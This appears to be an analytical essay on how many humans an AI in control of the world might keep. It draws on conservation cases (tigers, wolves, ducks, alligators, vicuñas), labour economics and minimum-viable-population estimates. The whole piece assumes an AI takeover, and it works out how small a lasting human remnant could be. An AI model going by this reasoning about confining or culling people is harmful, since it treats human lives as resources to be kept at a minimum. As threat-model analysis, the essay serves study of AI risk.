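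Defenders of tiger farms argue that a plentiful legal supply would lower the price of tiger parts and make poaching unprofitable. Opponents reply that a poacher does not have to feed a tiger for years before selling it, so farmed bone may never be cheap enough. Some buyers think wild tigers make stronger medicine and will pay extra for them. A legal trade could also attract new customers and let sellers pass off poached bone as farmed.

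Nobody has tested the argument cleanly. China banned trade in tiger bone in 1993, announced in 2018 that it would allow some medical use of bone from farmed tigers, and postponed the change within weeks after protests. The farms grew during the ban and poaching continued, so having farms was not enough to stop it, though poaching might have been heavier without them. India, which has most of the world's wild tigers, has no commercial farms and relies on protected reserves and patrols.

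Tiger farmers keep thousands of tigers and would presumably breed more if they could sell the products freely, so the case is poor evidence that a keeper with a use for a species keeps only a few. It is better evidence that usefulness can support a large captive population without protecting the wild one. If an AI could get what it wanted from captive humans, it would have no more reason to care about the rest than a tiger farmer has to care about wild tigers.

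### Wolves kept because the law requires it

Ranchers and hunters often object to wolves, because wolves kill livestock and the deer and elk that hunters want. By the 1980s, these conflicts had wiped out the Mexican wolf, a subspecies of the grey wolf, in the wild in the American Southwest and northern Mexico. The animals alive today descend from seven captive founders. The United States began releasing captive wolves into the wild in 1998 under the Endangered Species Act, which obliges the government to protect species at risk. Some people care about the wolves for their own sake, and the agencies that manage them are complying with the law, but neither motive has much to do with the wolves' usefulness.

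The Act requires officials to use only biological evidence, not economic costs, to decide when a species needs protection. In practice, the US Fish and Wildlife Service has to decide how many wolves are enough. In 2013 a team of scientists proposed 750 within the United States, but the agency shelved the proposal after prominent politicians in the region objected. A new plan in 2017, which state officials had helped prepare, set a target of 320.

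Carroll, Lacy and colleagues (2019) compared the two plans in *Biological and Sociopolitical Sources of Uncertainty in Population Viability Analysis*. Both plans used similar data and the kind of simulation that biologists use to estimate minimum viable populations, but their assumptions differed.

| | 2013 draft | 2017 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves wanted in the United States | 750 | 320 |
| New populations to establish in the United States | two | none |
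| Share of adult females assumed to pair | 50% | 77.6% |
| Risk of extinction within 100 years used as a yardstick | 5% | 10% |
| Specific limit on deaths caused by people | yes | no |

The share of females that pair matters because many adults in a wolf pack normally don't breed. If only a few wolves have pups, the next generation is more closely related than you would expect from the population's size, and the population has to be larger to stay healthy. In the wild population, 96 per cent of the wolves with known genetics descend from one exceptionally successful breeder. Mexican wolves are now on average as closely related as full siblings in an ordinary population.

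The low number then became a maximum as well as a minimum. The 2017 model assumed that managers would start removing wolves once the population exceeded 379, only 59 more than the 320 that count as recovered. Carroll and colleagues object that using a minimum viable population as both limits keeps the animals close to the risk of extinction indefinitely. If the estimate is slightly too low, a population held near 320 is at risk for as long as the policy lasts, whereas one growing to 2,000 is at risk for only a few years. In the simulations, only large populations kept more than 90 per cent of their present genetic diversity after a century.

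Under the 2017 plan, managers would also keep feeding 15 per cent of the wild wolves, partly to offset the effects of inbreeding and killing by people. The feeding lowers the risk of extinction in the model, so a smaller population looks acceptable. It also makes the wolves' survival depend on someone continuing to pay for it.

Politics seems to have influenced the result. The 2017 figure matched one the agency had already negotiated with state governments, mainly on social and economic grounds, and Carroll and colleagues conclude that the model needed optimistic assumptions to agree with it. Several of these researchers had served on one or both planning teams. Their analysis also partly supports the 2017 planners. Disagreements about biology accounted for 40 to 46 per cent of the difference it explained, and they think the best figure for pairing lies between the two plans' assumptions.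 Policy choices accounted for 20 to 31 per cent, and the rest was a mixture.

Sweden has had a similar argument about its wolves. European Union law requires it to keep them above a minimum that counts as favourable for the species, but scientists and politicians disagree about the minimum, partly because they disagree about how dangerous inbreeding is. The wolves descend from very few founders, which makes that danger harder to dismiss. The Swedish government has moved to lower its minimum from 300 wolves to 170, when the country had fewer than 400, and has used licensed hunting to reduce their numbers.

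Wolves are the clearest example of the critic's expectation that a keeper who finds a species burdensome and gets little in return will look for the smallest acceptable number. That number depends on an outside obligation, and both governments have tried to weaken it. An AI that kept humans only because other powerful agents required it to might behave the same way, especially if the requirement was only that the species survive. The comparison is much weaker for an AI that kept humans because it wanted something from them.

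### Do conservationists aim at the minimum?

The critic could reply, with some truth, that even people who love animals think in terms of minimum numbers. Williams and Madsen (2013), in *Stakeholder Perspectives and Values when Setting Waterbird Population Targets*, observe that the theory and practice of setting population targets have concentrated on preventing extinction and helping depleted species recover. For a species with 50 individuals left, a target of 500 is ambitious, and few conservationists would spend much time debating whether 50,000 would be better.

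American species recovery plans often set an acceptable risk of extinction. Carroll and colleagues examined such plans for 60 species and found risks ranging from 1 to 10 per cent. Of these plans, 73 per cent used 5 per cent. They suspect that planners chose this figure largely because it is the customary threshold in statistical tests. Applying it to all 2,348 species then protected under the Endangered Species Act would mean accepting about 117 extinctions.

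The minimum in a recovery plan is usually the number at which a species no longer needs special protection. Many conservationists want a larger population in the end. Eric Sanderson's 2006 article *How Many Animals Do We Want to Save?* described targets ranging from a population that can just sustain itself to one restored to historical numbers. Kent Redford and colleagues complained in 2011 that a conservation movement that counts avoiding extinction as success is like medicine practised at the door of the emergency room. American courts have similarly held that Congress meant the Endangered Species Act to help species recover as well as survive. A widely used standard in American planning calls for many large populations in different kinds of habitat, so that one epidemic or drought cannot destroy them all.

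Green, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *Implications of the prevalence and magnitude of sustained declines*, estimated how far above its minimum viable population a species should be to be safe. The usual estimate of that minimum assumes that conditions stay roughly the same, apart from random good and bad years, but real populations often go into long, unforeseen declines. Using 43 years of counts for 189 British bird species, and a rougher record going back almost 200 years, they estimated that a species has a 10 per cent chance of starting a decline of at least sixteenfold within a century. They therefore suggest multiplying the minimum by 16, so that a population could fall sixteenfold without dropping below it. A bird with a minimum viable population of 1,000 would need 16,000 before its numbers counted as favourable.

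That is still a threshold, and other planners start from a species' past state. Partners in Flight, a bird conservation programme in the United States and Canada, sets targets that would restore the populations of 30 years earlier. Green and colleagues think this is practical but arbitrary, since many species had already declined by then. The IUCN's Green Status likewise goes beyond whether a species is likely to die out and scores how far it has recovered. Conservationists do not usually want as many of every species as the land could hold. Green and colleagues reject the largest possible population as a target because birds that need forest and birds that need open fields cannot both have all the land.

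Geese show what happens when a species is far above its minimum and has become a nuisance. Most European goose populations have grown rapidly, and geese eat crops, foul parks and collide with aircraft. For the pink-footed geese that breed in Svalbard, the governments concerned agreed on a plan to hold the population at around 60,000 by hunting. Williams and Madsen, who helped write the plan, interviewed 26 people involved in managing waterbirds. The farmers' representatives worried about lost crops, but some said they could live with more geese if society paid for the damage. Hunters and conservationists both had reasons to want many geese.

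The greylag goose has increased even more, from about 30,000 birds in north-western and south-western Europe in the 1960s to around a million. Johnson, Heldbjerg and colleagues (2021), in *Setting population-size targets for geese causing socio-economic conflicts*, helped governments and other organisations choose a target population. The legal minimum is the smallest population that can play its normal part in nature. They say the target should be higher, to allow for things like recreation and culture. Experts estimated how the number of birds would affect crop damage, public health, air safety, hunting, people's enjoyment of geese and several other concerns. Representatives of the governments and organisations then decided how much weight to give each concern.

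Their preferred targets were about 20 per cent below the current population, or roughly 800,000 geese. The method could not have produced a remnant, because the lowest option was about a fifth below the lowest current estimates. Johnson and colleagues set that limit because they could not foresee managers wanting numbers much lower. If nobody had enjoyed watching or shooting the geese, there would have been far less to weigh against the damage they did.

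## When has usefulness kept a species numerous?

American hunters shoot millions of ducks every year, yet ducks are among the few groups of birds in the United States that are more numerous than they were in 1970. Alligators in Louisiana and vicuñas in the Andes have recovered from very low numbers, and people now sell alligator skins and vicuña wool under official programmes. Domestic cattle number more than a billion. People with a use for these animals did not settle for a few thousand of them. Whether that is good news for humans depends on why the animals stayed numerous.

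### Ducks and the people who shoot them

Duck hunters do better when more ducks fly past, so they want ducks to be numerous. American law makes them help pay for the wetlands where ducks live by requiring anyone who hunts waterfowl to buy a federal permit called a Duck Stamp. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *New Federal Duck Stamp Goes on Sale, Supporting Wetland Conservation Across America* (2026) reports that sales since 1934 have raised more than $1.3 billion and conserved over 6 million acres of wetland. Birdwatchers and stamp collectors also buy the stamp, so some of the money comes from people who don't hunt.

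Duck numbers fell in the early 1980s as wetlands disappeared. The United States and Canada responded in 1986 with the North American Waterfowl Management Plan (NAWMP), which Mexico later joined. The estimated cost of $1.5 billion seemed audacious at the time, according to Ducks Unlimited's *A New Plan for Waterfowl*. The Government of Canada's *Habitat Matters* (2025) reports that by March 2025, about $1.6 billion had been spent on securing habitat under the plan in Canada alone.

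The *North American Waterfowl Management Plan Update* (2024) restates the plan's first goal as "abundant and resilient waterfowl populations to support hunting and other uses". The plan's partners aim to keep breeding ducks at their long-term average, now calculated from 1974 to 2023. Regional planners can also prepare for a higher figure, which duck numbers exceed in only one year in five. Neither target is based on a minimum viable population. The agency that set a target of 320 Mexican wolves for the United States also runs the main duck survey, where it treats 33 million birds as slightly below normal.

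The *State of the Birds Report* (2025), by scientists from American bird conservation groups, compares ducks with other birds.

| Group | Change since 1970 |
|---|---|
| Dabbling and diving ducks | +24% |
| Waterbirds, such as pelicans | +16% |
| Sea ducks | −4% |
| Western forest birds | −11% |
| Eastern forest birds | −27% |
| Shorebirds | −33% (since 1980) |
| Birds of dry lands | −41% |
| Grassland birds | −43% |

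Grassland birds are the most useful comparison, because many ducks nest in the same northern prairies, in grass near small ponds. But hunting only partly explains the ducks' long rise. The report credits the Duck Stamp together with a federal wetlands law and government payments to farmers, and much of that money also serves other purposes. Pelicans and other fish-eating birds increased without hunters' help, mainly because the Clean Water Act cleaned up their water. Shy marsh birds such as the king rail have declined despite living near ducks, and the report suggests giving them shallower water and thicker plants in wetlands that people now manage for ducks.

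The ducks' gains have started to shrink. CBS News reported a 20 per cent fall in waterfowl since 2014. Dooley, Rhodes and Zimpfer (2026), in *Waterfowl Population Status, 2026*, estimate 33.4 million ducks in the main survey area, 6 per cent below the long-term average. Mallards are 26 per cent below theirs and northern pintails 48 per cent below, while canvasbacks are 32 per cent above. Much of the decline comes from farmers ploughing up grassland and draining ponds, because crops pay better than ducks on much of this land. The NAWMP update projects that over the next decade, undisturbed grassland in the northern plains will disappear 7 to 25 times faster than conservationists can protect it.

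The number of hunters is falling as well. *Waterfowl Hunter Numbers Continue to Decline* (Wait) reports that Canada had 125,635 resident waterfowl hunters in the 2022–2023 season, a quarter of the 1978 peak. The number of American hunters used to rise and fall with the number of ducks, but Petrie, Humburg and Soulliere found that it began to drop in the early 2000s even though ducks were plentiful. *Integrating hunter dynamics and waterfowl dynamics to inform harvest management* (Berl, Devers and colleagues, 2025) models hunters and mallards together and concludes that the decline would be hard to stop even under favourable hunting rules, because hunters are ageing and society is changing. The NAWMP partners are therefore looking for new supporters, such as towns that want wetlands to reduce flooding.

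### Alligator eggs

Louisiana's alligators were once in much worse shape than the ducks. Hunters took about 3.5 million hides between 1880 and 1933, and by the early 1950s alligators were so scarce that the harvest collapsed. The state banned hunting in 1962. It reopened the season in 1972 in a single parish (county), where 59 hunters killed 1,350 alligators. By 1981 it had extended the season to the whole state. The Louisiana Department of Wildlife and Fisheries' *Alligator Management* says that the wild population has grown from fewer than 100,000 to more than 3 million in 50 years.

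The state's main concern was the marsh. Private owners hold about 81 per cent of the coastal alligator habitat, and officials wanted them to have a financial reason to look after it. Landowners can profit from the hunting season, but eggs now support a much larger business. Since 1986 the state has allowed alligator farmers to collect eggs from wild nests, and the farmers lease that right from the marsh's owners. Robert Reigh explains for Louisiana State University's agricultural centre that this gives the owners income and an incentive to look after the marsh.

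This works because collecting wild eggs proved cheaper and more successful than breeding alligators in captivity, as the Louisiana Department of Wildlife and Fisheries' *Louisiana's Alligator Management Program* reports. The marsh feeds the mothers, and the farmer only has to hatch the eggs and raise the young until they are three to five feet long. Farmers then release a number equal to about 5 per cent of the hatchlings and sell the rest. Few wild hatchlings survive to that size, so releasing a small number can make up for collecting many eggs. In 2024, farmers collected 300,482 eggs and released 15,994 alligators. The farmed animals they sold that year brought in nearly $63 million, compared with about $8.5 million for the 33,363 that hunters took from the wild.

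The marsh owners' profits cannot explain how the recovery began, since alligators multiplied quickly during the ten years when nobody could legally hunt them. In the Los Angeles Times' *Louisiana gators thrive so farmers return quota may drop* (2021), a biologist, Linscombe, gives most of the credit to the elimination of the black market. But the population kept growing after the harvest resumed. LSU AgCenter's *Louisiana Continues as Home for Alligators* found that nest density about tripled between the early 1970s and 2002. It is harder to say how much marsh the owners would have neglected or converted if alligators had earned them nothing.

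In 2009 the world recession ruined demand for alligator leather, and farmers collected 29,822 eggs, down from 529,527 the year before. The wild population suffered no obvious harm. Surveyors estimated a record of nearly 68,000 nests in 2019 and 52,420 in 2024, still high by historical standards. Landowners are unlikely to give up their marshes over one bad year, but they might if demand never recovered.

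### Shearing the vicuña

The vicuña, a small wild relative of the llama, grows some of the finest wool in the world. The Incas rounded vicuñas up, sheared them and let them go. After the Spanish conquest, anyone could hunt them, and hunters shot them for the same wool. By the 1960s about 10,000 were left worldwide. EcoAméricas' *By a hair's breadth, Peru's vicuña avoids extinction... but now what?* puts Peru's share at between 5,000 and 10,000, roughly 1 per cent of the number thought to have lived there at the time of the conquest.

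People wanted vicuña wool just as much when they sheared the animals as when they shot them, so demand alone explains neither outcome. A hunter who spared a vicuña would have left it for the next hunter. Peru changed this by giving local communities the right to shear live vicuñas and sell the wool, which made the animals worth more to them alive. The National Wildlife Federation's *Return of the Golden Fleece* quotes Antonio Brack, who led Peru's recovery plan, as saying that conservation in such a poor country "must accrue in people's wallets".

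A fact sheet from CITES, the treaty that regulates international trade in threatened species, records that Peru's vicuñas increased from 10,000 in 1969 to more than 200,000 in 2012. People Not Poaching puts the world population today at around 500,000. As with the alligator, protection came first. CITES (2019) notes that countries throughout the vicuña's range banned hunting and trade from 1969, and that Bolivia sold no wool abroad until 2007. *Vicuna Use by Andean Communities* (Lichtenstein and Vilá, 2003) reports that there were already about 200,000 vicuñas when governments were only beginning to plan how to use them. The ban probably rescued the vicuña, and shearing has since given people a reason to tolerate so many of them. Herders need a reason because vicuñas compete with their livestock for grass, according to Jerry Laker of Scotland's Macaulay Institute.

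Legal shearing has not ended the shooting of vicuñas. According to Scientific American's *Poaching Upsurge Threatens South America's Iconic Vicuña*, people found more than 5,000 dead vicuñas in about five years, and a zoologist who leads a conservation group for the species called the official figures "just the tip of the iceberg". CITES considers the losses small compared with the total population. Poachers still profit from the high price of the wool but have no share in next year's fleece.

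Legal users pose a different risk. Macaulay Institute's *Vicuña and guanaco fibres for luxury* describes managing vicuñas by catching and releasing wild ones, fencing in large areas, or keeping them in paddocks. Fences make the animals easier to catch and guard, but some researchers fear that fencing will lead to domestication. The IUCN, as quoted by Solutions Site, has also warned of commercial interest in crossing vicuñas with alpacas. If the hybrids grew nearly as fine a fleece and were easy to farm, communities would have less reason to want wild vicuñas on their pastures.

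### Cattle and the aurochs

Thousands of years ago, people tamed some aurochs, the wild oxen that once lived from western Europe to India. Today's cattle are their descendants. A farmer who wants more milk or beef keeps more cattle, so the herds grew along with the human population.

Wild aurochs gained nothing from this. Tame cattle were easier to handle and supplied the same meat and hides, and people gave them the land where aurochs had grazed. Cattle could replace aurochs for every use except hunting. Polish kings kept the last herd for their own hunts and had local people look after it, but the hunts did not need many animals. The last known aurochs, a cow, died in the Jaktorów forest in 1627.

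The aurochs is extinct as a wild animal, but measured by its living descendants, domestic cattle, it is one of the most successful large animals ever. Farmers decide where cattle live and have bred them for particular bodies and temperaments. The history of cattle is therefore strong evidence against the prediction that a useful species will be few, but it gives no reason to expect that such a species will stay free.

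### What the wild recoveries had in common

Ducks, alligators and vicuñas all became more valuable in total as their numbers grew. Another nest means more eggs to sell, and another vicuña means another fleece. But a laboratory that already has enough axolotls gains very little from one more.

It was also cheaper to let these animals live wild than to raise them in captivity. Marshes and mountain pastures fed them at no expense to the people who wanted their eggs and wool. Axolotls and cattle were cheaper to raise in captivity, so their keepers didn't need the wild populations. Cheap wild production isn't enough to keep a species numerous, however, because it also benefits poachers, as it has with tigers.

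The tiger lacks someone who pays to keep it and can count on the proceeds. Louisiana landowners who maintain marshes collect payment for the alligator eggs found there. Andean communities that give up pasture to vicuñas have the right to shear them. Nobody owns wild ducks, but governments limit how many each hunter may shoot and spend the hunters' fees on wetlands.

Finally, the users would not accept a substitute. The money for these animals comes from hunters who want a morning in the marsh rather than a farmed duck from a shop, and from shoppers who insist on alligator handbags even though cowhide also makes good leather. People who only want meat or leather have mostly turned to cattle and other livestock.

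Three successes cannot show that all four conditions are necessary, and all three also relied on laws against overhunting. But the conditions help explain the failures, since at least one was missing for each useful animal that people let dwindle in the wild.

### Would the same conditions protect humans?

The most promising condition for humans is that a species takes fewer resources to produce in the wild than in captivity, since people already support themselves and an AI would have to house and feed captives. But this protects a species only while its land has no better use. An owner leaves a marsh to alligators only until a better use for it comes along, and ducks are losing the prairies to crops. An AI able to cover farmland with solar panels would likewise have another use for the land that feeds people.

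A single AI in control of the world might easily have a secure claim to humans, since it would have no poachers to worry about and could collect any future benefit itself. But Clark's work on whaling shows that even a sole owner sometimes does better by using up the stock. Several competing AIs might treat humanity as hunters once treated the vicuña, each taking what it could before the others did. Unlike vicuñas, humans can hold property, and if AIs respected it, people could pay for their own upkeep.

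Whether an AI would benefit from keeping more humans depends on what it used them for. It would benefit if it used them for labour and had no good substitute. The lack of a substitute is the hardest condition to meet, since a superintelligence could presumably build machines that did any job better.

Economists have a well-known reply to this worry, the principle of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 1,000 computer chips or bake 100 loaves, while a person can make 1 chip or bake 10 loaves. The machine is better at both, but it gives up ten chips for every loaf it bakes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a chip. If the machine buys bread from the person at five chips a loaf, it saves five chips on each loaf, and the person earns 50 chips an hour instead of making 1. Both gain from the trade, however much better the machine is at both tasks.

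*AGI will not make labor worthless* builds on this argument. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans do. The essay argues that human labor will still be worth something because humans and AIs are imperfect substitutes, better tools will make human workers more productive, and the people who own AIs will spend part of their gains on things other people make. The last reason no longer applies if AIs have taken power and own themselves. The author also agreed with a commenter that comparative advantage guarantees a person work, but not enough pay to eat.

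The bread example shows why. The machine bakes ten loaves in six minutes, so an hour of human baking is worth at most six minutes of machine time to the AI. Say that building and running a machine takes one kilowatt-hour of energy for each hour it works. The baker then saves the AI at most a tenth of a kilowatt-hour an hour, or one kilowatt-hour in a ten-hour day. A person's daily food contains nearly three. Growing it uses far more energy than that in sunlight, which solar panels on the same land could have turned into electricity. An AI that fed the baker in return for bread would use more energy than it saved.

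This result assumes that the AI can build as many machines as it likes. If machines were scarce, six minutes of machine time might be worth a great deal, and so might an hour of human work. Human labour would be safest early on, while the AI still had too few chips and robots to do everything it wanted.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar case with a standard formula for an economy's output:

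Y = A·L^a·K^b

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of workers, and K is capital, such as machines and buildings. The exponents a and b add up to 1 or less. In a competitive market, a worker's wage is what one more worker adds to output, which is a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b. If AIs can do everything human workers do, they count as workers too, and L can grow enormously. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, a thousandfold increase in workers alone lowers wages by about 94 per cent. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages still fall by half, because something the formula leaves out, such as land, has not grown with the rest. A would have to double to bring wages back to where they started, and it might well do so. Epoch AI describes the argument as plausible rather than airtight.

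*On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that there will probably always be some jobs that people want humans to do, such as in entertainment and sport, just as people still keep some horses for pleasure. No economic law ensures that there will be enough of these jobs for everyone. They also depend on customers who prefer a human, and an AI that cared only about results would not have that preference.

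In the simple model of a keeper, where everyone produces the same amount, labour protects either everybody or nobody, but real people differ in what they can do. If only a few thousand of the most gifted could produce more than the land and energy that kept them alive were worth, an AI that wanted human labour would have a reason to keep only them.

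## How small could a lasting human population be?

A few thousand people might not last. An epidemic or a run of bad luck could wipe them out, or they could become so closely related that many of their children would be sickly or infertile. Biologists have rules of thumb for how many animals a population needs to survive these dangers, and several researchers have made similar estimates for people on space voyages or other planets. The main estimates for people range from about a hundred to about 40,000.

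### Effective population size

Each person carries two copies of almost every gene, one from each parent, and many genes come in several versions. A population loses a version when the last people carrying it happen not to pass it on. This can happen in a population of any size, but it happens much faster in small ones.

Biologists measure the loss of genetic variety as a fall in heterozygosity, the chance that a person's two copies of a gene differ. They compare real populations with an idealised one that stays the same size, where each child's two copies are random draws from all the copies in the previous generation. A population of N people has 2N copies, so there is a 1 in 2N chance that both draws land on the same copy. Heterozygosity therefore falls by a fraction 1/(2N) each generation.

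Real populations usually lose variety faster than this, mainly because some individuals have many more offspring than others. The effective population size, Ne, is the size of the idealised population that would lose variety as fast as the real one. The share of the original variety left after t generations is

(1 − 1/(2Ne))^t

A population with an effective size of 50 loses 1 per cent of its remaining genetic variety each generation. After 100 generations, which for humans is 2,500 to 3,000 years, it has about 37 per cent of the original left. A population with an effective size of 500 has about 90 per cent left after the same time. Over a single century, about four human generations, even the smaller population would lose only 4 per cent, so a keeper that wanted humans for a short time could manage with very few.

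### The 50/500 rule

The geneticist Ian Franklin proposed in 1980 that a population needs an effective size of at least 50 in the short term and 500 in the long term. Jamieson and Allendorf (2012), in *How does the 50/500 rule apply to MVPs?* (an MVP is a minimum viable population), trace the 50 to animal breeding. Breeders had found that choosing the best animals as parents could not make up for the harm of inbreeding if inbreeding rose by 2 or 3 per cent a generation. Franklin thought wild animals might be more vulnerable, so he set their limit at 1 per cent, the rate at an effective size of 50.

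Franklin's figure of 500 concerns a population's ability to adapt to new conditions. Mutation slowly creates new genetic variety, and in a large enough population it replaces what chance removes. Franklin estimated the size at which gains match losses from the number of bristles on fruit flies' abdomens, a trait he treated as not affecting a fly's survival.

Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Genetics in conservation management*, propose doubling the effective sizes of 50 and 500 to 100 and 1,000. They calculate that five generations at an effective size of 50 would reduce wild animals' ability to survive and reproduce by 26 per cent on average. In theory, an effective size of 142 would keep the loss to 10 per cent. They settle on at least 100, partly because natural selection may remove some of the harmful genes that inbreeding exposes. For the long term, they argue that adaptation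 depends on genes that affect survival and reproduction, so bristles are the wrong trait to study. In their fruit-fly data, rare visible mutations were 37 per cent more common in flies recently caught in the wild than in flies whose ancestors had lived at an effective size of 500 for more than 50 generations.

Franklin, Allendorf and Jamieson defended the old 50/500 rule the same year. They objected that the proposal to double its numbers neglected natural selection's power to remove harmful genes and offered neither new results nor convincing theory. Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook replied in *50/500 rules need upward revision to 100/1000* (2014) that they had reviewed the evidence on natural selection and reached a different conclusion. They added that the evidence might justify more than doubling the numbers.

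The fate of a population that stays below the long-term number matters more for a human remnant. Bradshaw (2014), in *We're sorry, but 50/500 is still too few*, warned that conservationists who do not aim for populations in the thousands are managing for extinction. Jamieson and Allendorf think this misreads the 50/500 rule. A population with an effective size below 500 slowly loses some of its ability to adapt, but it may survive for a very long time if nothing else goes wrong.

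Their example is the South Island saddleback, a New Zealand bird. When rats reached the last saddlebacks' island in the 1960s, conservationists moved 36 birds to two rat-free islands. By 2012 the species had more than 2,000 birds but little genetic variety. The mainland saddlebacks had been far more genetically varied, but introduced predators had wiped them out by the early 1900s. British otters have also been spreading for decades, although Thomas, Chadwick and colleagues (2025), in *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, estimated their combined effective population size in the regions studied at only about 171. Frankham and colleagues accept that a population below 1,000 is not doomed in the short to medium term.

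People in an AI's care might need less genetic variety than wild animals do. Inbreeding does less harm in comfortable conditions, and the AI could protect people from changes they would otherwise have to adapt to. The larger numbers would be more relevant if the AI left people to cope with new diseases and a changing climate on their own.

### From effective size to a head count

Converting an effective population size into a number of people requires the ratio between the two. In *Effective population size/adult population size ratios in wildlife*, Frankham (1995) analysed 192 estimates from 102 species, and conservationists have often used his average ratio of about 0.1. At that ratio, an effective size of 500 requires 5,000 people, or about one in 1.6 million of those now alive.

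A ratio of 0.1 is probably too low for humans. Jamieson and Allendorf advise taking the ratio from similar species, because it varies enormously. It is below 0.001 in some sea fish, which lay huge numbers of eggs, and above 0.3 in some species that have few young. Waples (2024), in *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation*, adds that some low ratios result from the way they are calculated. In his invented example, a population varies between 30 and 1,000 animals, and its effective size is always 0.4 times its actual size. Dividing the average effective size by a different kind of average of the actual size, as some researchers have done, gives a ratio of 0.11.

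Waples also gives a formula that helps estimate effective size in humans. In a stable population, the effective size is about 2/(1 + φ) times the number of parents, where φ is the variance in the number of children per parent divided by the average number. If family sizes differ only by chance, φ is 1 and the effective size equals the number of parents. If the variance is twice as large, the effective size falls to two-thirds of the number of parents.

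In a human population, though, several generations are alive at once. If people live to about 80 and have children at an average age of 28, one generation makes up about 35 per cent of the population. The ratio for the whole population is therefore between about 0.23 and 0.35, and 0.3 is a reasonable round figure.

Chimpanzees seem to be similar. Ferreira da Silva, Borges and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time*, find an effective size close to 500 for the chimpanzees of Guinea-Bissau. They cite an estimate of 1,908 animals, so the ratio is about 0.26. The comparison is rough because the true number of animals could be anywhere from 923 to 6,121.

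| Effective size | Variety left after 5 generations | Variety left after 100 generations | People needed at a ratio of 0.1 | People needed at a ratio of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 37% | 500 | about 170 |
| 100 | 98% | 61% | 1,000 | about 330 |
| 500 | 99.5% | 90% | 5,000 | about 1,700 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 95% | 10,000 | about 3,300 |

Frankham's ratio counts only adults, so children would add to the numbers in the 0.1 column. A keeper could also lower the ratio. *Framework for assessing genetic variation in livestock* reports a median ratio of 0.03 across more than 500 breeds of farm animals, presumably because breeders let a few prized males father most of the young. An AI that bred people for particular traits in the same way would need nearly 17,000 of them for an effective size of 500.

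### Estimates from other species

Simulations can also cover dangers other than genetic ones. In 2003 Reed and colleagues simulated 102 vertebrate species to find the population size that would give a 99 per cent chance of lasting 40 generations, which for humans is roughly a thousand years. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* (Wang, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2019) gives their median result as 5,816 adults and cites two later surveys with medians of 1,377 and 4,169.

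Some conservationists concluded that 5,000 adults was a sensible minimum for any species. Flather and colleagues found little support for this. Biologists had watched half of the 102 species for less than two generations, so Reed and colleagues had to extrapolate a long way to reach 40 generations. Once Flather and colleagues allowed for some of that uncertainty, the plausible minimums ranged from 425 to 54,712. Estimates varied widely even for a single species. Nine estimates for the grizzly bear ranged from 395 to 44,259, and those for the mountain gorilla ranged from 630 to 11,919.

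Flather and colleagues think no single minimum population size can apply to all species, because survival depends so much on the threats a population faces. North America had 3 to 5 billion passenger pigeons in the 1800s, and the species still died out. The researchers nevertheless suspect that most species need thousands of individuals rather than hundreds, divided among several populations.

Wang and colleagues' own results are much lower. For 36 species of fish in the Yangtze River, they estimated minimum populations of 42 to 320, not accounting for catastrophes. Long-lived, late-maturing fish needed larger populations than the others, which is a reason not to apply the lowest figures to humans. Some mammals have recovered from very small populations, such as the northern elephant seal, which increased from about 20 animals to at least 30,000 in 75 years. But successes like this are easier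 to notice than the many small populations that disappeared. In a study of isolated herds of bighorn sheep, every herd with fewer than 50 animals died out within 50 years.

### Estimates for human crews and settlers

The best-known human estimates come from people planning journeys to other stars or settlements on Mars. The anthropologist John Moore made one in 2003. Smith (2014) gave a much higher figure in *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging*. Marin and Beluffi (2018) considered a far longer voyage in *Computing the minimal crew*. Salotti (2020) counted working hours instead of considering genetics in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*.

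| Estimate | Question | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | How many people could find partners and avoid too much inbreeding on a 200-year voyage? | 150 to 180 |
| Smith | How many would stay genetically healthy for about 150 years despite a severe catastrophe? | 14,000 to 44,000 |
| Marin and Beluffi | How few founders would be enough for a 6,300-year voyage to succeed in every simulation? | 98 |
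| Salotti | How few people could make everything they needed on Mars? | 110 |

Moore's crew would start as young, childless couples and have their children late, to have fewer generations and less overcrowding. Marin (2017), in *HERITAGE*, tested this plan with a program that simulates each crew member's life. In the simulation, the ship arrived with about a third as many people as it left with, and about a fifth of them showed some inbreeding.

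Smith used formulas from population genetics instead of simulating individual lives, and he wanted a large safety margin. He recommends 40,000 people, including 23,400 of reproductive age, whom he treats as the effective size. That is a high estimate because it ignores differences in family size. But even if the effective size were only 0.3 of the total population, it would be 12,000, far above any of the conservation rules. Smith has also accepted a smaller number. Centauri Dreams' *Optimal Worldship Populations* (2014) quotes him as saying that a crew of 10,000 could "survive even a bad disease sweep".

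Marin and Beluffi get by with so few people because their simulation controls births closely. Their ship holds 500 people. Each year the program checks how many are on board, allows women an average of three children if there are fewer than 450, and otherwise stops new pregnancies until enough people have died. Over the 6,300-year voyage, the birth rule mattered more than the size of the crew. Under Moore's fixed rule of about two children per woman, a crew of 150 died out a tenth of the way through, and a crew of 14,000 lasted only until about year 1,300.

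The 98 people in the simulation are also only the founders. The population soon grows to about 450, and the one disaster, which kills 30 per cent of the crew, comes 2,500 years into the voyage, when the population is large enough to recover. On these assumptions, a lasting population is therefore several hundred people.

Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit because they leave out mutation, natural selection and the chance loss of gene versions. If 450 people have an effective size of 150 to 200, chance loss would leave them with only about 55 to 65 per cent of their original genetic variety after the voyage's 175 generations. The simulation also forbids all inbreeding, but this can only have meant inbreeding between fairly close relatives. A child born seven generations later with no inbreeding anywhere in the family tree would need 128 different founders as ancestors, more than the 98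 available.

Salotti compares the hours of work needed to survive on Mars with the hours settlers have available. A larger group can share things like vehicles and air systems, so each person has less to do. He assumes that people can work for an average of about 31 per cent of their lives, after allowing for sleep, rest, childhood and old age. A group of 110 has just enough time for the work, half of which consists of social activities such as raising children and caring for the sick. Salotti calls this a rough estimate. It is less relevant to people whom an AI fed and housed, because they would not need to run their own industries.

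*Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* describes a simulated Mars settlement that needed an even smaller starting population of 22 people. But the settlement only had to last 28 years, about one generation, with at least ten people alive.

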